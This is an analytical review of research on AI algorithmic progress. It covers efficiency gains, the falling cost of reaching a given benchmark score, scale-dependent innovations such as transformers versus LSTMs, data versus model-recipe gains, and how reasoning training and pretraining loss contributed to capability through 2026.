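Ho's best guess is that algorithmic efficiency, counting all stages of training, improves about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Ho finds even the central figure hard to reconcile with how little some algorithms have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a 10-fold annual improvement would imply a millionfold gain in efficiency, yet their designs are fairly similar. Ho suspects that better data, including text generated by other models, explains much of the discrepancy. If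 physical compute grows 5-fold a year, Ho's interval would put compute's share of progress between 29% and 70%.

### Falling prices

Companies rarely disclose how much compute they use for training, but they publish what they charge. The price of reaching a given score reflects inference compute rather than training compute, but the two are related, since a smaller model takes less compute to train and to run. Hernandez and Brown found that training and inference in image recognition had become more efficient at similar rates.

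Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling by a factor of about 13 a year. They tracked the cheapest way to reach various scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science, and games of skill such as chess. Early in 2025, for example, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question.

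The cost of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. The rate is 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new capability until competitors catch up.

The 13-fold figure reflects more than algorithmic progress, because prices also fall when chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* (2026) points out in its summary of the full report that ordinary customers save less than the figure implies, because they don't keep switching to the cheapest model.

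In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues tried to isolate algorithmic progress. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price per token that any provider charged. Among models that offered the best performance for the money, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 per year between April 2024 and November 2025.

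They then repeated the analysis with only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies compete to host these models, so their prices should stay close to the cost of running them. Dividing by the fall in hardware prices left an improvement of about 3 times a year. This figure is still a residual, so it would include other changes, such as a change in how much money hosting companies were willing to lose.

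In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) combined this result with three estimates based on training and estimated progress at about 2.5 times a year, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5. This is much lower than Ho's best guess of 10, partly because it is mainly meant to describe the efficiency of running models. Tadepalli also notes that existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude.

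The price of reaching a given benchmark score is falling, but the best models are becoming more expensive to run. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. When they held the cost of running the test constant, scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast. A researcher who counted only training compute would attribute much of the rest of the improvement to better algorithms, even though it came with higher spending on inference.

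## Whether better algorithms themselves need more compute

Most estimates of effective compute assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute on every training run. A scale-dependent improvement saves a larger proportion on larger runs, so a developer gets its full benefit only by paying for a lot of compute. If most algorithmic progress is like this, compute accounts for more of the past gains than is usually estimated, and better algorithms would do less to make up for a shortage of chips.

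Hans Gundlach, first author of *The Price of Progress*, led a team that tested the assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (published November 2025, later revised). The team trained small models with and without particular innovations to try to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated from historical data.

### Taking the innovations back out

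The biggest innovation of the period was the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models. Its attention mechanism relates every token directly to every earlier one, whereas the LSTM (long short-term memory network) it replaced reads tokens one at a time and carries a running summary forward.

Gundlach's team first measured the smaller innovations. In a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

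| Innovation | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising signals before the attention step instead of after it | 1.87 times |
| The AdamW optimiser instead of stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 times |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of token positions | 1.44 times |
| The SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17 times |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | under 1.05 times |

None of these doubled efficiency, and their combined effect was smaller than the separate results in the table suggest. Going back to the older version of four components at once multiplied the compute requirement by only 1.33, whereas multiplying the separate results predicts 3.55. The researchers suspect that components work better with others from the same era. If so, experiments that remove one component at a time overstate what each one contributed.

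With every tested change included, the modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM. Published estimates for three innovations the team didn't test raise the total to about 76 times. The three are better datasets (3 times), better tokenisers (1.6 times) and mixture-of-experts designs (2 times), which split part of the network into many sub-networks and run only a few for each token. The total is still about 290 times too small to explain a 22,000-fold gain.

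### Gains that grow with the training run

The shortfall could arise because the test models were tiny. To test this, Gundlach's team trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, tuning the learning rate separately for each design. Both designs followed a scaling law. After subtracting an estimated floor of 1.9, the transformer's loss fell in proportion to C^−0.093 and the LSTM's to C^−0.067, where C is training compute.

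The small difference between the exponents compounds as compute grows. To keep up with a transformer that gets ten times more compute, an LSTM needs 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24, times more. The transformer's advantage therefore widens by a factor of about 2.4 with every tenfold increase in its compute. On the fitted curves, the advantage grew from 7.9 times at a higher loss to 29 times at a lower one, and the team extrapolated it to 77 times for the largest budgets of 2017. A transformer with the four older components had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern one's, so replacing those components seems to help about equally at every scale.

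The second scale-dependent improvement was the move from Kaplan's to Chinchilla's advice on balancing model size and data. The team calculated the gain rather than measuring it, using the Chinchilla formula to work out how much compute a developer would have wasted by following the older advice. The gain is about 1.2 times at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7 times at 1.3 × 10²² and 18 times at 10²⁴. These numbers rely on DeepMind's original constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected. It is also unclear how closely most developers followed either rule.

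At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which the team uses as the compute budget for 2023, the gains multiply to

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360,

where 352 comes from replacing LSTMs with transformers, 3.7 from rebalancing size and data, and 2.6 from everything else. In natural logarithms this is 5.86 + 1.31 + 0.95 = 8.12, so the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the measured gain. The transformer alone makes up 72%. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same innovations would give a gain of only about 20 times, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law implies for a decade.

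The estimate for 2023 depends on extrapolating the fitted curves to around 65,000 times the compute of the largest experiments, which used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. Over that range, small errors in the exponents matter a lot. When the researchers made the gap between the exponents 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. When they let those losses change too, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million times, though the curves then no longer fit the experiments well. Changing the assumed floor made much less difference.

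The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in all of these variations, which makes "most" a much safer conclusion than 88%. However, researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap.

The true share could also be higher. The research organisation Forethought points out in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* that the team treated mixture-of-experts designs as a constant twofold gain. Two other studies found that this gain grows with compute, and estimated it at 7 times for 10²² FLOP and 20 times for 10²⁰ FLOP. These estimates are hard to reconcile, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

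### Why the rate depends on the starting point

Scale dependence also means that algorithmic progress has no single rate, because the rate depends on which algorithm is used for comparison. Suppose a developer adopts a mixture-of-experts transformer once and then changes only the amount of compute, which grows about fourfold a year. Gundlach's team calculate that the developer's models become 63% more efficient every year compared with an LSTM, because the LSTM falls further behind at each new scale. Compared with an ordinary transformer, the models are always twice as efficient (taking the twofold gain as constant), so the rate of progress is zero. The 63% annual gain would stop if compute stopped growing, so a forecast that assumed it would continue would be badly wrong.

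Byrnes (2026) argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the well-known eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact of this kind. One commenter on the post doubted this because the data behind the estimate include many models from after 2018, of different sizes and dates. If later models were no better for the same compute, the commenter argued, the fit should have shown no progress. This is right in principle, but later models also tend to be larger, as the commenter acknowledged.

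### When a better algorithm gains nothing

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use two simple equations to show why scale dependence matters. A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

- capability = A × T
- capability = min(A, T) × T, where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two

| | A | T | A × T | min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
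| Starting point | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Better algorithms only | 8 | 4 | 32 | 16 |
| More compute only | 4 | 8 | 32 | 32 |
| Both | 8 | 8 | 64 | 64 |

When capability is A × T, doubling the quality of the algorithms doubles capability. When it is min(A, T) × T and A is already at least T, the same improvement adds nothing, because there isn't enough compute to make use of it. With compute fixed at 4, capability cannot exceed 16, however good the algorithms are. But a developer who already has the better algorithms gets four times the capability from doubling compute, instead of twice.

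If algorithms and compute double together, capability rises from 16 to 64 under both equations. So if they have always grown together, we can't tell from past data which equation is right. The equations would give different results only when compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving.

Cunningham and colleagues present min(A, T) × T as an extreme case, and the evidence suggests that better algorithms depend less on compute than this formula implies. Transformers were already several times as efficient as LSTMs in training runs of around 10¹⁵ FLOP, so they were an improvement even at small scale.

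They also offer a more hopeful explanation for the historical pattern. Developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were scaling up. A company preparing a huge run has little reason to look for methods that only help small ones, and a researcher with few chips can't check whether a method would work in a huge run. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for different improvements, as academic groups with small budgets already do to some extent. The NanoGPT speedrun fits this explanation, since its volunteers had a reason to improve training at one small scale and made it more than twenty times faster.

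### Testing innovations one at a time

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tried to sort innovations by whether they need scale. They call a method compute-dependent if it brings large benefits at high compute but helps little, or even does harm, at low compute, and compute-independent if it brings similar benefits at both.

From published results, they estimated gains of 20 to 50 times for the transformer, 7 to 11 times for mixture-of-experts designs and about 5 to 7 times for sparse attention, which relates each token to only some of the earlier ones. They class all three as compute-dependent. The compute-independent methods gave smaller gains, such as 1.7 times each for rotary position encoding and layer normalisation.

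They then trained models similar to GPT-2 at two sizes, for 50,000 steps each. In the table, a figure below 1 means the method made training less efficient. Multi-query attention saves memory by sharing part of the attention calculation, and FlashAttention runs the attention calculation faster on the chip.

| Method | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
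| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of these with FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Multi-query and sparse attention did better in the larger model, as the researchers had expected of compute-dependent methods. But the methods labeled compute-independent lost much of their advantage when the model roughly doubled in size, which is hard to reconcile with that label. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

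The published gains for multi-query and sparse attention in the larger model, 0.93 and 0.96, are probably too low. Both reached a lower loss than the plain model within the same number of steps, which should give a gain of at least 1 by the paper's own definition. Correcting the figures would make the case for compute dependence somewhat stronger.

One of the researchers, Henry Josephson, argued in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that if the most valuable methods look useless in small experiments, developers need large ones to discover them. The researcher Tom Davidson objected that developers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though fewer experiments are now close to the size of the largest runs. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company may use dozens or hundreds of top-end chips, far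 more than most outsiders can afford. This seems right, and it means developers need a good deal of compute to find such methods, but he has in effect conceded that they don't need the largest training runs.

A developer can benefit from a compute-dependent method without having the most compute, as long as it has enough for the method to work. The final training run of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800 chips, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.8 million GPU-hours on better chips and performed no better. DeepSeek relied partly on a mixture-of-experts design, which Sanderson and colleagues count as compute-dependent.

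### Progress at the frontier and behind it

Experiments on small models can't show what drove the scores of the best commercial systems. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for the answer in data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted this equation:

ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + β log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

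Here y is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge and reasoning test, adjusted for guessing. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which allows for scores changing more slowly near 0% and 100%. The period effect captures methods that spread across the whole field, the developer effect captures a company's own methods (the "secret sauce"), and the remainder captures what is specific to one model.

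The estimate of β is 0.79, so multiplying compute by ten adds 0.79 to the log-odds. Being in the latest of the three periods instead of the earliest adds 0.69. The shared progress therefore had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5.

They used the equation to break down the rise in the best score, from 30% for Meta's Llama 2 70B to 85% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They also used it to break down the fall in size of the smallest model from a major developer that could score at least 15%.

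| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Best model | Smallest model scoring 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared algorithmic progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Peculiarities of the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (rounded separately) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Compute at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold, and Mertens and colleagues conclude that it explains 80 to 90% of performance differences there. The compute needed to reach a modest score of 15% fell 50-fold among major developers. It fell close to 8,000-fold when the researchers included smaller developers, though they don't publish the details of that calculation.

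These findings are compatible because a developer can use better methods to get either a higher score or a smaller model. The leading companies chose higher scores and also increased their compute, and a 7.5-fold gain from methods is small next to a 5,000-fold increase in compute. Some of the saving at modest scores may come from distillation, which the researchers count among a developer's own methods.

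The frontier result depends on a doubtful estimate of GPT-4.5's compute, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which comes from the website LifeArchitect.ai and is 200 times the outside estimates for the original GPT-4. If the true figure were a tenth as large and β stayed the same, compute's contribution would fall from 2.9 to about 2.1, which would still be most of the total. Compute also remained the largest factor when the researchers dropped every model whose figures came from the website.

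A bigger limitation is that the study leaves out reasoning models and ends in March 2025. Some Claude models advanced the frontier in 2026 with comparatively small training runs, so the finding that frontier progress comes mainly from larger runs may be less accurate now than it was for the earlier period.

The equation also assumes that efficiency gains are the same at every scale. Mertens and colleagues partly tested this by checking whether β had changed over time, since new scale-dependent methods should make extra compute more valuable in later models. They found no statistically significant change. This fits the finding of Gundlach's team that changes to the transformer after 2017 helped about equally at every scale. The major scale-dependent change, the switch away from LSTMs, was already over by 2022.

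### What the label covers

Part of the disagreement over algorithmic progress comes from the name. Byrnes, who admits to having no experience of training language models, separates five things that people put under it:

- **Changes to the learning algorithm**, such as new network designs and optimisers. Byrnes guesses that these have raised efficiency by less than 10 times since 2018, or about 30% a year, not counting the transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction.
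- **Methods that make long inputs practical.** These are probably very important, but Byrnes can't put a number on them.
- **Engineering for particular chips.** This takes constant work but has a ceiling, because a chip can't run at more than 100% of its capacity.
- **Better data**, including text from human experts and the outputs of stronger models.
- **Changes that efficiency doesn't capture well**, such as reasoning training and the ability to handle images.

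Gains from chip engineering are easy to count twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, then buys more chips, and communication between them lowers the figure to 40%. Its engineers then get it back to 60%. The company could call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but an analyst who has already counted the extra chips at 60% would be counting the same improvement again. In support, a commenter on the post gave figures in which large training runs between 2019 and 2025 used between 30% and 55% of their chips' capacity, with no steady improvement.

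The same commenter thought the low estimate for learning algorithms was wrong, because Gundlach's team had tested about six innovations and the field had produced more than 40. One of them, the optimiser Muon, might double efficiency by itself. A member of the team replied that their study covered only innovations up to the first half of 2023, the same period covered by the estimate they were trying to explain.

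Data is the largest gap in the evidence so far. The team ran no experiments on it, and testing how well models predict a fixed text barely measures the benefit of better data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge gives the example of Meta's older Llama 2, which probably knows more than Alibaba's Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008 and the history of internet spam, though nobody thinks this makes it the better model. Developers have stopped training on much of that material, which improves the abilities people care about but may worsen the prediction of ordinary web text.

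Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the efficiency gains from data and from model recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They trained models on different combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data raised efficiency 12.0 times, and better model recipes raised it 3.7 times. The two gains were largely independent, since adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. Together they come to about 44 times over six years, or 1.9 times a year.

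Byrnes had guessed at a roughly similar balance for nanochat, a recent program that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests this 600-fold saving might combine factors of 8 from better data, 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms and 2.5 from chip engineering. These factors are guesses that happen to multiply to the right total, so they add little independent support.

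Patel and Han doubt that their proportions hold for large models. A small model has little capacity, so its developer has to choose the text carefully. A large model may be able to learn from mediocre text without much harm, and strict filtering would leave so little text that the developer would have to repeat it many times. Forethought cites a study that found filtering helps less as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all.

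According to Patel and Han, model recipes mainly helped by making large training runs possible, keeping them stable and within memory limits, and a test at 10¹⁹ FLOP doesn't measure that benefit. The original GPT-4 probably used about two million times as much compute as the largest of these experiments. At that scale, the estimate of a 12-fold gain from data is likely to be too high, and the estimate of a 3.7-fold gain from model recipes too low.

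## What pretraining and reasoning training each contribute

Most of the measurements so far concern pretraining, and several leave out reasoning models. thezvi points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the newer model is far more capable. thezvi concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from reasoning and other training after pretraining. Either progress had become less dependent on compute, or OpenAI was using the compute outside pretraining.

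### How reasoning training works

Reasoning training starts from a pretrained model that can already solve some problems some of the time. GPT-4 could make productive use of written-out reasoning before OpenAI trained any model specifically for it, and OpenAI gives this as its motive for developing reasoning models. In a common version of the method, one training step goes like this:

1. The model writes 64 separate attempts at the same problem.
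2. A program checks the final answers and gives each correct attempt a reward of 1 and each wrong one a reward of 0.
3. The training software subtracts the average reward. If 16 of the 64 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25.
4. The software adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the positive attempts more likely and the tokens in the negative ones less likely.

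If every attempt at a problem fails, or every attempt succeeds, all the adjusted rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Reasoning training therefore depends on how good the pretrained model is. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. If it solves the problem only once in 10,000 tries, that chance is 0.6%, and nearly all the compute spent on the problem is wasted.

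Because the reward depends only on the final answer, training reinforces any habit that tends to lead to correct answers, such as checking a result or starting again with another method. These habits make answers longer. A model does a fixed amount of calculation per token, so writing out intermediate results lets it apply more calculation to a problem and refer back to them.

Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. It will get all 20 right only 36% of the time. If it rereads its work and corrects four errors out of five, it gets each step right 99% of the time and the whole solution right 82% of the time.

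None of this lowers the pretraining loss, because developers measure that loss on the pretrained model. As Kaplan notes, it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Developers also measure it on fixed text, and the model writes no reasoning before it predicts each token.

### What each stage costs

The imaginary model with 100 billion parameters needs about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to write one attempt of 20,000 tokens. Training on that attempt takes about three times as much, for a total of 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. At 64 attempts per problem, a million problems would take about 10²⁴ FLOP, or a ninth of the compute used for pretraining. They would take more than a ninth of pretraining's chip time, because chips do fewer useful operations per second when they generate text one token at a time.

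The developer does reasoning training once, but the longer thinking uses extra compute each time a person uses the model. At 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per answer, about 250 million answers would use as much compute as the reasoning training on a million problems.

Reasoning training also gets much less information from each token than pretraining does. Pretraining compares the model's prediction for every token with the actual token in the text. In reasoning training, an attempt of 20,000 tokens produces only a pass or fail result, which is at most one bit of information.

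### Equal loss, unequal ability

Anthropic published losses and capability scores in December 2026 that, as reported by 机器之心, allow comparisons between models with almost the same pretraining loss. Losses are comparable only between models from the same company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
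| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o with practically the same loss. GPT-4.5, which did not have reasoning training, scores only 10 points higher than GPT-4o despite its lower loss. In this period OpenAI seems to have gained about twice as much from reasoning training and longer thinking as from better pretraining. The comparison is a little unfair to pretraining, though, because GPT-4.5 might have been a better starting point for a reasoning model than GPT-4o was.

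The three Claude models are harder to interpret because a model can benefit from another model's pretraining. In December 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* relayed a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic had finished training a larger model, Claude 3.5 Opus, and decided not to release it. Anthropic reportedly used Opus to write training data for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to help produce the rewards for Sonnet's reinforcement learning. If so, some of Sonnet's later improvement came from a large pretraining run, even though Sonnet's own loss stayed the same.

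Efficiency can also improve while the loss curve stays flat. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly lower loss than the earlier Claude 3 Opus (0.279 against 0.295), but Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens for Sonnet and $75 for Opus. For much of 2024, developers seem to have used better pretraining mainly to make good models cheaper.

In 2026, pretraining loss and capability improved together. Between Claude Fable 5, released in June, and an unreleased model from November, the loss of Anthropic's models fell from 0.250 to 0.225 and their AECI scores rose from 169.9 to 186.3. However, an unreleased model from August scored 1.6 points lower than Claude Opus 5.5 despite having a lower loss (0.238 against 0.243).

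### Did reasoning models speed up progress?

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI progress had accelerated, using four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, ranging from a single straight line (the slowest) to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date (the fastest).

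A flexible curve can fit past data well and still be useless for forecasting, so the researchers fitted each curve to only the earlier data and checked how well it predicted the next six months. They repeated the test, adding one data point each time, until they ran out of data.

Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about 2 to 3 times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves predicted individual measures nearly as well, so the evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence for any particular growth rate.

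WeirdML V2 scores showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted them best. On this test, models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on conditions like these. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change.

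The three measures that accelerated consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, told Patel in *How Does Claude 4 Think?* (2025) that these were basically the only areas where reinforcement learning had conclusively worked so far. We therefore can't tell from Epoch AI's finding whether AI also began to improve faster at work that is harder to check.

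The acceleration also came at different times for different companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of short posts begun in 2024, separates the ECI trend by developer and finds that the rate of improvement roughly doubled at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. Many people credit Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents that help with its research, but nostalgebraist asks why it couldn't be the effect of large-scale reasoning training, which would have reached Anthropic a year later than OpenAI.

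This suggestion is reasonable, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already gained 7.6 points over its predecessor by February 2025 without any change in loss. Reasoning training may therefore have been helping Anthropic well before its trend changed. Outsiders can't settle the question from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

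### Toby Ord's argument about poor returns

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning yields little improvement for the compute it uses, and that its early gains took little compute only because developers had started from such a low level. His evidence came from two charts that OpenAI had published with o1. They plotted the model's accuracy in a mathematics competition, one against reinforcement learning compute and the other against inference compute.

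In both charts, accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, but the line for reinforcement learning was only about half as steep as the line for inference. Raising accuracy from around 20% to 80% took about 100 times the inference compute, and Ord estimated that the same improvement would take about 10,000 times the reinforcement-learning compute. Ord also estimated that multiplying reinforcement-learning compute by about a million would bring the same benefit as multiplying pretraining compute by 100.

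Gains like these can still require little extra compute at first. The table shows how much total training compute rises with each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning if pretraining stays the same.

| Reinforcement learning relative to pretraining | Rise in total training compute |
|---|---|
| From 0.1% to 1% | 0.9% |
| From 1% to 10% | 9% |
| From 10% to 100% | 82% |
| From 100% to 1,000% | 450% |

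The first three tenfold increases in reasoning-training compute together don't quite double total training compute, but the fourth makes it five and a half times as large. The outside estimate that Grok 4's reasoning training was nearly as large as its pretraining would mean that xAI had used up the three smaller increases by mid-2025. Ord also argued that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning, which adds to the cost of every answer.

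The arithmetic in the table is hard to dispute, but Ord's estimate of the returns is based on one model's results in one competition. It applies to doing more of the same training, and developers have had two years to find better methods, problems and ways of checking answers. Like a scaling law for pretraining, the line on OpenAI's chart can't rule out a more efficient method.

Progress also continued for longer than Ord's argument would suggest. GPT-5.2 came out in late 2025 with about the same pretraining loss as GPT-4, so a lower loss can't explain why it was better than the first reasoning models. Epoch AI tested eight curves in April 2026 and found that a straight line still described the progress of reasoning models well, although few of the curves could have represented a slowdown. The gains since then are weaker evidence against Ord's argument, because pretraining was improving again.

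Ord has argued that the hourly cost of running some models is approaching the cost of human labour. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* takes the opposing view. A reader of that post suggested checking whether the inference cost of tasks doubles faster than the time horizon. If both double at the same rate, the cost per hour of human work replaced stays the same, even though the longest tasks cost more in total. If cost doubles faster, longer time horizons may have little practical use until prices fall.

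### Has the compute only moved?

If developers had simply moved compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, the total used to train a frontier model should have kept growing. Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP is therefore important evidence, if the figure covers both stages. McCandlish confirmed that it includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). So for most of these models, reinforcement learning did not push total training compute past 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold that lawmakers had chosen with large pretraining runs in mind.

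McCandlish credits better algorithms with much of the recent progress, as IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports. Anthropic believes it trains its models more efficiently than its competitors do, so its figures may not be typical of the industry.

"Most" leaves room for important exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and probably Opus 5.5 too. After the disclosure, Nesov halved the chip time in an earlier estimate of about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the Claude Opus 4 models. Many of the studies of algorithmic progress rely on outsiders' figures for training compute, which can evidently be very inaccurate.

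Nesov also explained why frontier models may still need large training runs despite better methods. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the methods discovered since then are three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10²⁶ FLOP to reproduce it, and more to match Fable 5.2. Nesov expects Anthropic's next large pretraining run to take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. These figures are guesses, but they fit the usual pattern of developers combining better methods with more compute.

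Some of the compute has moved to inference and to experiments that come before the training run. The 10²⁶ figure may not cover these, because a total for one model's training run would normally leave them out. Reasoning training has therefore made pretraining compute a worse guide to what a model can do, but AI progress as a whole still depends on compute.

Developers can also partly substitute one stage for another. Kaplan warned that if companies agreed to limit pretraining, they would probably switch to smaller pretrained models with very heavy reinforcement learning, and might slip next-token prediction into the later stage. But reinforcement learning can't fully replace pretraining, because it needs a model that sometimes succeeds.

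### Why pretraining loss fell faster in 2026

OpenAI published the losses of 13 models in November 2026. Cotra and Denain left out OpenAI's unreleased model and fitted two connected straight lines to the rest. They found that losses began falling about seven times as fast in February 2026, at 0.156 a year instead of 0.022. According to 机器之心, METR estimates the speed-up at about 4 to 10 times and found no comparable acceleration in the ECI.

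OpenAI expects a given fall in loss to bring larger gains in ability as its models approach the floor on loss. Capability scores should therefore have risen faster when loss fell much faster, but they did not. Gains from reasoning training may have slowed at the same time, the ECI may not capture some of the new abilities, or the loss curve may exaggerate the change.

thezvi reports that Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, and that OpenAI acknowledges having only a small amount of test data. thezvi doubts that this explains the result. A more specific concern is that OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for the change. Suppose the new tokens contain 10% more text on average. A model that predicts text equally well would then have a 10% higher loss per token, so GPT-4o's 0.904 would be equivalent to about 0.82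 with the old tokeniser.

An error like this would make progress before 2026 look slower than it was, and so exaggerate the later acceleration. It would not explain the fall in 2026, unless OpenAI had changed the tokeniser again. Microsoft has since measured its MAI-2 model on OpenAI's test data, with the same tokeniser, and got a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes it less likely that OpenAI's recent losses are low only because of a peculiarity of its training data.

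Anthropic's curve shows a much smaller acceleration. Its loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. It then fell about twice as fast, at roughly 0.043 a year, to the unreleased November model. The acceleration is even smaller if we count only released models, up to Fable 5.2 (0.237). A few models over seven months can't establish a trend, but a sevenfold acceleration seems to have happened at OpenAI rather than across the industry.

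The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation specific to OpenAI. OpenAI had tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then, around March 2026, it produced a model known as Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI had also acquired more computing power than it had been able to use for pretraining, so once it solved its technical problems, it could apply the delayed improvements and do larger training runs in quick succession. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and the pretrained model behind GPT-6.2 Astra, which is long enough for a large run, as these usually take three or four months.

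gw presents this as the explanation to beat and doesn't claim to have proved it. It fits the reports from late 2024 that large pretraining runs had disappointed OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and it would explain why Anthropic's curve bent less. It also implies that the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the delayed research and the spare compute. This had not happened by November 2026, when OpenAI's unreleased model had a loss of 0.732, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

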